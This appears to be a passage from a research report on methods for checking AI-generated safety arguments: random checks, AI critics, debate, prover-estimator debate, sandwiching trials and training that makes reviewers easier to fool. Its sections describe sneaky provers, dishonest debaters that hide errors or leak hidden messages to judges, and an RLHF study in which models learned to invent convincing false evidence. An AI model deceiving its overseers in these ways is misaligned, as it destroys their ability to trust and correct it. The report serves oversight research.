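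The rule works because the score of a false claim cannot grow on average. At most 90.1% of the time it is divided by 0.901, and otherwise it drops to zero, so its average never rises above 1. If more than one false claim in 20 reached a score of 20, the average would be above 1. The first theorem makes this argument precise, and the limit on false acceptance holds whatever strategy the AI system uses, even one that adapts to the questions. The second theorem, already applied to long arguments, gives a minimum for how often true claims are accepted.

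Neither theorem assumes that errors in different rounds are independent, but the bounds must hold however the conversation has gone so far, which is a demanding condition. A reviewer's average success rate on past checks does not establish c, since a system could arrange accurate answers in a way that makes her more likely to make a mistake.

Reviewers will also want to follow up on answers that look suspicious. They can do this under the model as long as a fixed share of the checks stays random, but only the random checks count toward the guarantee. If only a fifth of the checks on the conference schedule are random, the total number of checks required rises from 332 to 1,663.

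The paper compares redoing a whole multiplication with making five smaller checks, each a round of Freivalds' test. To meet the error targets, someone who recalculates the whole product must get it right 95% of the time. Someone who uses five rounds must get each one right about 98.9% of the time, because a correct product has to pass all five. Under the paper's assumptions about effort and difficulty, five is the only number of rounds that meets both targets, because four let through too many wrong products and six reject too many right ones.

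### Simulations without human reviewers

The paper's experiments used language models in both roles. One model answered a multiple-choice question and defended its answer. A second model challenged the weakest part of the defence, then accepted or rejected the answer. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and from Humanity's Last Exam, which supplied 513 still harder ones. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first answer unchanged.

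| Questions | Answering model | Reviewing model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 3 of 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% |

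Haiku's acceptance was good evidence that an answer was right on the easier questions, but not on the harder ones, where it accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest it may have lacked the knowledge to check hard claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. A human reviewer questioning an AI system about an unfamiliar safety argument could easily do the same.

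The researchers also told Sonnet to deliberately defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences, and 9% when Sonnet had been told that its reviewer was a smaller model. The difference could be due to chance. These runs don't test the theorems, because Haiku's questions were unrestricted and no check had a known chance of exposing an error.

### Training AI systems to write checkable answers

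Developers can also try to make answers easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2022, developers train one model to convince a weaker one and train the weaker one to resist false claims. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied this method to school mathematics problems in 2024. They trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect solutions that it would accept.

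The training made the helpful prover's solutions easier to check for people with limited time, a result that Zhang and colleagues also cite. But people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as its training went on. The method is therefore most useful to someone who already knows which kind of prover wrote the answer, which a reviewer of a safety proposal may not know.

Later work aims for firmer guarantees. Amit and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer a fixed verifier's questions about each of its results. The verifier limits the chance of accepting a wrong result from any model, however it was trained. The chance of accepting a right result is an average over the kinds of problem the model is given. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) treat a task as a computation that occasionally asks for a human judgement, and design procedures that need only a few of these judgements to catch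 a wrong claim. But they define the correct answer by those human judgements, so their work does not address the problem of tasks that are hard to supervise.

Making an answer easier to read may not make it easier to check. In a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, explanations from a language model helped people work faster but also led them to accept convincing errors.

### Which parts of a safety proposal qualify

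The guarantees need a claim with a definite truth value and checks with a known chance of exposing an error. Some parts of the lie-detector proposal meet both conditions:

| Claim | Definite truth value? | Known chance of exposing an error? |
|---|---|---|
| The detector classified 96% of the test answers correctly | Yes | Yes, by recounting all of them or a random sample |
| The software holds back every answer until the detector has scored it | Yes, once someone has specified the software exactly | Yes, because a formal proof can cover every case |
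| The detector catches at least 90% of the next model's requested lies | Yes, for a fixed collection of questions | Yes, once the model exists, if the questions are random and the model does not behave differently under test |
| Unrequested lies leave the same traces as requested ones | Only once someone has defined a lie and a matching trace | No |
| The risk of deployment is acceptable | Only once someone has set a limit | No |

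Random checks are useful for the test set, where a person may have to read each answer to see whether it is false. If 5% of the labels are wrong, reading 59 random answers will turn up at least one wrong label 95% of the time. Finding none would be good evidence that fewer than 5% are wrong, though some might still be.

Rejecting at the first failure suits a claim that there are no errors. It is a poor test of the claim about requested lies, which allows the detector to miss one in ten. A detector that caught 95% of them would satisfy the claim but have only a 23% chance of catching 29 lies in a row. The reviewer should test several hundred lies and count the misses.

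A reviewer could even write the proposal's main argument in Lean. As in *The Positive Defect Problem*, Lean would check the implications, and the disputed facts would enter as assumptions. This could be worth doing for a long argument, because Lean would reject a conclusion that depended on an unstated premise. But it would accept the claim about unrequested lies as an assumption, without any evidence. To prove that claim, somebody would have to define a lie in terms of the numbers inside a model. People can check a formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem against the accepted one, but there is no agreed definition of a lie to check a formal definition against.

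The larger obstacle is that a reviewer doesn't know how likely each check is to expose a mistake. Nobody can draw a random sample of the lies that the next model will tell for its own reasons, or list every place where the reasoning about them could fail. She can guess the likelihood, but the result depends heavily on her guess. Suppose she believes that each check would expose a false claim 10% of the time, and the true figure is 1%. After 29 passes, she will think that a false claim had less than a 5% chance of getting this far, when it had a 75% chance. If all her checks use lies that a model was asked to tell, they may have no chance of exposing a detector that fails only on unrequested lies, even if she runs a thousand of them.

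## Using AI critics and debates to expose errors

A reviewer who cannot think of a check that would expose a mistake can ask an AI model to look for one. In the simplest arrangement, one model acts as a critic and lists possible flaws for the reviewer to check. This works when a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. Suppose a critic reports that the lie-detector team's code counts unfinished answers as honest. A reviewer who would never have looked for this can read the relevant code and see whether the critic is right.

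### A single critic

OpenAI ran two of the best-known early tests. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid workers to find flaws in summaries of stories and articles, either alone or with eight critiques from a model. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted. Workers found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without. The people who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the assisted workers' objections valid, compared with 73% for the unassisted workers. But assisted workers raised more objections, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

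The same study suggested that a model can often detect that a summary is flawed without naming the flaw, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. A reviewer should therefore ask a critic both to list the flaws in a text and to estimate how likely it is to contain a serious one. If the list is short but the probability is high, the text may have a serious flaw that the critic did not list.

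In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so they knew what the critic should find. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent 50 minutes on each review, but it also invented bugs more often. Critiques with more claims included more real bugs but also more false alarms, and the researchers did not know which balance was best. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's list found more problems than contractors working alone, and invented fewer than CriticGPT did.

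The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters marked only 6% of "flawless" answers as similarly poor. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers where it had reported a problem. About three quarters of those reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

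Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that an AI critic reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. These reactions do not measure how many bugs the critic misses. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely on it too much and that models may learn to game its checks. The critic and the model that writes the code are both part of Codex, OpenAI's coding system, so they may well overlook the same mistakes.

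AI critics of scientific papers are closer to what a safety reviewer needs, but their results vary widely. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested models on papers with planted errors. The best single model, GPT-5.5, detected 71.6% of the errors, and all the models together detected 83.3%. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers with one planted logical error each, and the best system mentioned only 27% of the errors. That system ran on a small model, but a rival system using a model about fifty times larger mentioned 21%.

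The wording of the request may explain part of the difference. *FLAWS* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 did poorly when asked to review a paper but better when asked to find errors. *ProReviewer* reports that its system recorded some errors in its working log but left them out of the final review. A reviewer of the lie detector should ask the critic directly for errors and read its working log as well as its final review.

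### Why somebody has to check the critic

Human experts have confirmed that AI critics notice things people miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One of them thought the AI reviews were very good on technical matters, while the human reviews made points that require years of experience. According to *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026), the same study showed that AI reviewers overlapped strongly with one another and made too much of minor points. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports similar views from a trial at AAAI, a large AI conference, where authors and reviewers valued the AI reviews for catching technical errors but complained of misreadings, factual mistakes and excessive length.

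A false objection can look as serious as a true one. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* gives the example of a critic that accuses a team of testing on its training data, although the team's paper documents that the two sets were kept separate. *Intent-Aware Schema Generation And Refinement For Literature Review Tables* (2025) reports that a researcher examined 25 model-written critiques of tables that compare papers. Six were too generic to help, five contained factual errors, and five sounded right but proved unsound on close reading.

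How much a critic helps therefore depends on how well the reviewer can tell real flaws from invented ones. Suppose a critic lists ten flaws in the lie-detector proposal and three are real. A reviewer who classifies nine in ten correctly will accept, on average, 2.7 real flaws and 0.7 invented ones, so about four fifths of what she accepts is real. A reviewer who cannot tell the difference and accepts half of each will accept 1.5 real flaws and 3.5 invented ones, so only 30% of what she accepts is real, the same share as in the critic's list. The same reviewer could easily be 90% accurate on objections about the code and unable to tell real from invented objections about unrequested lies.

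A second model can remove some false alarms first. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used GPT-5 to find possible objective mistakes in published AI papers, then used GPT-5 again to check each one. This saves time, but the same model can make the same mistake in both passes.

AI critics can also make reviewers less independent. In a trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial this small proves very little, but the risk is plausible and easy to avoid if each reviewer writes down their own objections before seeing the critic's.

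### How a debate works

A reviewer who cannot judge an objection may still be able to judge a reply to it, or a reply to the reply. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei built on this idea in 2018 when they proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue before a less capable judge. In the version that splits a question into smaller ones, it runs like this:

1. One model states an answer and the other takes the opposite side.
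2. The first model gives a few smaller claims that together would make its answer true.
3. The second model picks the claim it considers weakest and says that it is false.
4. The first model defends that claim with still smaller claims, and the second attacks one of those.
5. They continue until the judge can check the disputed claim directly. Whoever is right about it wins the whole debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about a large change to a computer program. The critic says that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The code's author traces the function step by step to show that the result is right. The critic replies that one step calls an outside library that does not behave as the code's author says. The code's author cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that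 the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

Debate can greatly reduce how much of an argument a judge has to check. If each round cuts the argument in half and keeps the half that contains the disputed step, an argument of a million steps can be narrowed to one step in 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The judge then checks only that step.

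Honesty should win because any argument for a false conclusion must contain a false claim or a bad inference, which the opponent can attack. To defend a false claim, the dishonest debater needs another, and so on until the judge can see that one is false. An honest debater never has to defend a falsehood. Training both models to win should therefore discourage lying. As in an interactive proof, the judge can be much weaker than the debaters, but debate also rewards one powerful system for exposing the other's errors.

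The judge must still decide the final point correctly and be able to see, at each level, whether the smaller claims imply the larger one. The judge must also stick to the disputed point instead of rewarding the more impressive speaker. Random mistakes by the judge slow training, but a consistent bias would teach the debaters to exploit it.

Suppose two models debate whether the lie detector recognises lies or only instructions to lie. The defender says that the test set includes 200 answers in which the team told the tested model to lie but it told the truth by mistake, and that the detector classified nearly all of these as honest. The opponent could attack the team's choice of questions or its definition of a lie, but it focuses on the 200 answers, arguing that the team had already used them to fit the detector, which may have memorised them. The defender replies that the team kept its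 fitting and test data separate. The opponent then names two files and says that the same 200 identification numbers appear in both. The judge opens the files, finds the numbers in both and rules against the detector, without needing to know how it reads the tested model's activity.

She has learned only that one argument for the detector contained a false claim. The detector might still recognise lies. The verdict is evidence about the detector itself only if the defender was skilled enough to use a sound argument had one existed.

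### Experiments with hidden text

Researchers who test debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may question it, but no opponent takes part. A safety reviewer who asks an AI system to explain its own proposal is in the same position as the judge in consultancy.

Julian Michael and others (2023), Akbir Khan and others (2024) and Zachary Kenton and others (2024) ran the main early experiments. Many of these used questions about short stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. After hearing the arguments, the judge chose between two answers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the three studies found that judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Michael and others used human judges and found that many mistakes under consultancy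 happened because the consultant had obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have quoted. Khan and others found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

These results are less relevant than they appear to a reviewer who cannot follow an argument. The judges lacked a text, and giving them the story would have solved most of their problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage. In two studies from 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. Kenton and others also tested mathematics, programming and logic, with a weaker model judging stronger ones, and found smaller gains over consultancy. Someone reviewing a safety proposal usually has the whole document and still cannot tell whether it is right,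 so only the experiments in which the judge lacks skill resemble that job.

The early comparisons also measured debate against an unusually bad adviser, a consultant that had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so debate could look good by comparison even if it didn't work well. "Open consultancy" is a fairer test because the model chooses which answer to argue for.

### Experiments where the judge lacks skill

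Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, giving the judge all the information about each problem. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer to each problem. In consultancy, it then defended the answer. In debate, a second copy of the strong model, the critic, also said whether it agreed and why. The judge, a weaker model, then decided whether the answer was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and the researchers could check every answer automatically.

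The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right answers and a score for recognising wrong ones. If 70% of the answers were right, a judge who accepted everything would be 70% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 41%. The table shows how much debate raised this score. The last column shows the share of a reviewed set of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

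| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems the judge can solve alone | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65% | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
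| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59% | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52% | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs, and the Gemini judge improved even though it could solve only an eighth of the puzzles by itself. The improvement came largely from fewer false acceptances, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points while false rejections stayed about the same. This is the kind of improvement safety work needs. A consultant's defence had made judges more likely to accept the answer whether or not it was right. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant did not close the gap with debate, so debate's benefit there did not come merely from giving judges more text to read.

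The other two pairs failed. Their critics were no better at spotting wrong answers than the judge was alone, and the judges checked less when a critic was present. They treated the critic's opinion as testimony and summarised it. From only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge and the judge verifies what the critic says. The first pair's gain was also sensitive to wording, falling from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

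Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When the researchers removed the later speeches, the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. So for a single review, a company could ask for one independent critique instead of running a debate. The later speeches might still matter in training, but the experiment did not test this.

In the three successful pairs, the judge's score also ended within 3 points of the critic's own, so a judge who copied the critic would have done about as well. That is fine if the critic is honest, and these critics were free to say what they believed. But debate was invented for cases where the better-informed side is trying to deceive the judge, and these results don't show what happens then. There is some evidence that the difficulty grows with the gap in ability. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025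 study by Joshua Engels and others that compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate did best at a given difference in strength, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

### When nobody can find the error

Debate can fail even with a perfect judge. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated-arguments problem, which had arisen in practical experiments with debate. A dishonest debater gives an argument so long that both sides can know it contains an error but neither can find it.

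Her example uses prime numbers. Multiplying two primes of several hundred digits each gives a number x. A standard test quickly shows that x is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, which no known method can find in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, splits the possible divisors into ten ranges, and claims that none contains a divisor of x. At least one of the claims about the ranges must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which. It has to pick a range, which the dishonest debater then splits into ten smaller ones. If only one claim in ten is false at each level, an honest debater who guesses will follow the error down through six levels about once in a million debates.

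Something similar could happen with a safety proposal. Suppose an AI system gives a 300-step argument that the lie detector will keep working on the next model. A critic notices that the same argument would apply equally well to an older detector that failed. Some step must be wrong, but the critic has read all 300 and cannot find it. If the rules require the critic to name a step, the judge will probably accept the unsound argument. If the rules let a critic win by saying there must be an error somewhere, critics will say the same about sound arguments. A judge could count the older detector's failure as evidence against the argument, but often a critic will have only a suspicion.

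One solution is to make the debater write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it. An honest opponent can then win without solving an impossible problem. But this gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the debater only has to spell out the disputed part. For a large program, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of code works.

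### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, no longer requires the opponent to find the error. The opponent only has to judge how likely each claim is to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare it to code review, where finding a bug is difficult but a reviewer can often tell which parts are risky and ask for tests. The procedure has two players, a prover and an estimator:

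1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator says how likely it is to be right.
2. The prover splits its argument into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each claim, and may add how they are connected, for example that exactly one of them is false.
4. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. The prover splits that claim in turn, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

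At the last level, the prover's reward is:

reward = direction × (truth − estimate)

The direction is 1 if the prover's answer was "too low", −1 if it was "too high" and 0 if it was "about right". The human judge decides the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Nobody knows the truth at the earlier levels, so the prover gets a reward for detecting that the estimator's new probabilities are inconsistent with its previous one. The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's.

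Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither player can tell which. The estimator gives each a probability of 90%. If the prover picks one and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" also earns the prover nothing on average. The prover no longer benefits from the hidden error, because the estimator has already allowed for it. An honest prover does better against a dishonest estimator. If the estimator assigns a true claim a probability of only 30%, the prover says "too low" and gains 0.7.

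The honest prover's success depends on a condition called stability. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims cannot greatly change the probability of its conclusion. More exactly, if each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then:

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

An argument is stable when ρ is small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to threaten the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority verdict has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. In a chain of 20 steps that must all be true, ρ is 20, and a 1% chance of being wrong at each step can become a 20% chance of being wrong about the conclusion.

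Without stability, the procedure can reject sound arguments. A dishonest estimator can assign each of 20 true steps a probability of 95% and claim that exactly one is false. This gives the conclusion a probability of zero, yet the prover can object only that the estimate for any single step is 5 points too low. The estimator would give the same probabilities for an argument with one hidden flaw, so the procedure cannot distinguish the two arguments and rejects both. The procedure still gives a dishonest prover no advantage on average. A company that fears false acceptances more than false rejections would prefer this kind of failure.

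The procedure would probably reject the 300-step argument for the lie detector, even if the argument were correct. It would work better for a case that rested on several separate experiments, none of them essential. For mathematics, where a conclusion often depends on every step, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply proofs for Lean to check and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

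This result is a theorem, and nobody has yet shown that the method works with real language models. The theorem assumes that training brings the players close to their best strategies, and that an honest prover knows the answers to its own smaller claims. It guarantees correct answers on most questions, but not on any particular one. The limit on the estimator's effort includes a factor that grows eightfold with each extra claim in a split, from 512 for three claims to about a billion for ten. The way the paper's earlier version defined stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

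### A correct verdict can still mislead

Even if the honest side always wins, a debate may also influence what the judge believes about other questions. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater usually has many true arguments to choose from and can pick the ones that serve its own purpose. In their example, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe with evidence that also suggests poor maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms an opinion about who is to blame, which nobody had debated.

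An AI system debating whether the lie detector is ready could do the same. It might correctly show that the detector is not ready, using only true examples but choosing ones that make a rival method look attractive. The company would be right to reject the detector, but it might then adopt the rival without reviewing it properly.

Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for a formal kind of debate in which the debater reports a probability at every step. If the debater nudges each report slightly in one direction, its chance of winning hardly changes, but the judge's record of the debate accumulates information about the hidden message. Doubling the number of steps roughly doubles this information, until the record conveys the whole message. The guarantee about winning holds only if each nudge is less than 1 part in 2,400, so by this formula the nudges would convey much information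 only over millions of steps. A debater that chooses whole arguments in ordinary language has far more freedom, but the theorem does not measure how much.

As a partial remedy, the opponent can look for a steady lean over many steps instead of waiting for one bad report. Checking 100 steps together can reveal a lean about a tenth as large as checking a single step can. This check gives the judge more work and catches only this way of passing information. Holland and colleagues ran no experiments. A company can take a simpler precaution by writing down the question before the debate and treating any other belief the judge picks up as unreviewed.

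### When the last point is itself in dispute

Debate is supposed to end on a claim the judge can check, such as which version of a library is installed. A debate about whether to deploy the next model with the lie detector would probably end on claim 7, that unrequested lies leave the same traces as requested ones. One side would cite an experiment on a small model, and the other would say that small models are a poor guide to large ones. Experts who disagreed about the detector would then disagree about whether the small-model result applies to the next model, so critics can fairly say that debate has only moved the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues raised the same difficulty about subtasks that stay fuzzy.

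The judge does not always have to settle the final point, because it may be enough to know how much depends on it. Suppose the experts cannot agree whether an exaggeration counts as a lie. If the company has a separate and reliable way to catch exaggerations, the case for deployment is the same either way, and the judge can leave the dispute open. But the case fails without claim 7, so a judge who gives that claim a 50% chance of being true cannot give the whole case more than 50%, however well the defender argues the rest. She should refuse approval until someone runs a better experiment. In prover-estimator debate, an estimator can likewise express doubt about a claim without proving it false, and an argument that is too sensitive to doubtful claims does not pass.

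This reply handles open disagreement well, though it means rejecting some proposals that would have worked. It also assumes that debate brings out the disputed point. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will expose hidden assumptions in scientific proposals the way they exposed wrong answers to puzzles, but they have not tested this.

The reply does not help when all the judges share a mistaken belief, because a debater who attacks that belief will lose. Training would then teach both models to say what the judges believe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human judgement among the problems that debate has yet to solve.

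## Testing a review procedure on cases with a known answer

Before a company relies on its reviewers' verdict about anything important, it should give them test cases whose answers the testers know and the reviewers do not, and count how often the reviewers are wrong. This gives the company a better chance of discovering a mistaken belief that all its reviewers share, which it cannot discover by asking them about it.

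The test should include both sound and unsound cases, and the testers should count false acceptances and false rejections separately. Suppose a company gives two panels the same 40 old proposals, of which 30 were sound and 10 unsound. One panel approves everything, so it is right in 75% of cases. The other approves 20 of the sound proposals and one of the unsound ones, so it is right in about 73%. The first panel scores higher even though it approves all ten unsound proposals.

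Small tests also provide little evidence about rare failures. A panel that catches all ten unsound proposals in a test could still miss up to 26% of such proposals in the long run, at 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to catch 299 out of 299.

### Non-experts judged against experts

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed testing oversight methods on tasks where a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The design is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out the procedure:

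1. Choose a task that experts can judge reliably and non-experts cannot.
2. Ask the non-experts to get reliable work out of the model with the oversight method under test. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written.
3. When the non-experts are satisfied, have the experts judge the result and compare it with what the model does under expert supervision.
4. Improve the method and repeat.

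In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, and doctors then check it. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any expert. The aim is to find a method that works on the first attempt, because with such a model nobody could check the result afterwards.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which participants could only chat with the model and existing answer keys took the place of experts. One group answered 100 specialised exam questions. Another answered 100 questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. With the model's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without help. The results cover only four people per task, because the team left out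 one person in each group who had beaten the model without help.

Later trials have been less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the 2022 data and found that people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy would score higher than either the person or the model alone, but it would stop working once the model could correctly answer every question the person could.

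They then ran two trials with questions that few participants could answer unaided, on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people questioned a model that was right on three of every four questions. Participants scored 55% before talking to it and 71% afterwards, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its answers. Some of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly raise their overall accuracy, but it helped on the questions the model got wrong.

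The second trial gave people more time and better tools. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after reading the model's answer. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. Those with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. Doing the research also made the freelancers more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

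Participants with these scores could still be useful as reviewers. Accepting every answer gives 75% accuracy but catches no errors, and a safety reviewer might give up a few points of accuracy to catch some. The trials do show that a method can look helpful and still be no more accurate overall than trusting the model. One remedy is to give people only the cases where they are likely to do better than the model. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the model was more accurate than people when it was confident, and people were more accurate when it was not. This remedy works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right.

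Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who want software but cannot specify or check it properly, and has an expert judge how close the result comes to what they wanted. For the lie detector, a company could have staff with no background in the subject review claims about today's model, then ask specialists to mark their verdicts. It could not do the same for claims about lies that the next model tells without being asked to, because no specialist could reliably mark those verdicts.

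### Training that makes reviewers easier to fool

Researchers can also use known answers to test whether training a model changes how well people judge it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval teaches a model to hide its errors. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually involves training a "reward model" to imitate people's ratings, then training the main model to get high scores from it.

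The team used reading questions with two possible answers and programming problems with automatic tests. For the programming problems, they replaced the reward model with a simple rule that rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, much as a hurried person might check it. They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, at three minutes each, and ten students to judge the programs, at ten minutes each. The reviewers did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. After training, the share of correct outputs barely changed, but reviewers approved more outputs. The last two columns show how often they accepted a wrong output.

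| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of answers to similar questions | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the model's made-up evidence was sometimes nonsense, and it might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, it invented convincing statistics and defended the same answer throughout. Its wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a drop in effort doesn't explain why their tests missed the errors.

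A later attempt to reproduce part of the study casts doubt on its explanation. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the stories at all. The main model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers, so training could only teach the main model to sound correct.

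They supplied the missing text, switched to a newer model, made some smaller changes, and repeated the training with the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near 50% but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original effect therefore seems to have depended on more than the missing text.

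*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes the original team's reply. The team says cutting long texts is common outside the richest laboratories, and that they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The critics answer that the team never mentioned these choices in the 2024 paper and presented its training as standard practice.

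The critics are more convincing on what the reading results show about ordinary training, though they reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human reviewers. The false acceptance figures still come from real people, who did have the stories in front of them and became much easier to fool. The programming result is less affected. The code cut short about a third of the programming prompts, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training a model on approval gives it an incentive to mislead people.

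A review panel's measured error rate applies to the model that produced the test cases. If the panel missed 30% of the errors in one model's proposals, the company should measure that rate again after any training that rewarded the model for pleasing reviewers.

### Finished but unpublished research

A company can also test reviewers on research that is complete but not yet public. Nobody can look up the result, and an AI model cannot have learned it in training.

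*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data have changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

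They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing setups and running hundreds of experiments. But they tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them within hours and wrote papers about negative results. One agent tried a few ways of building a detector, failed, and concluded that no such detector could exist. The grader called this "proof by example". A rerun of that question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

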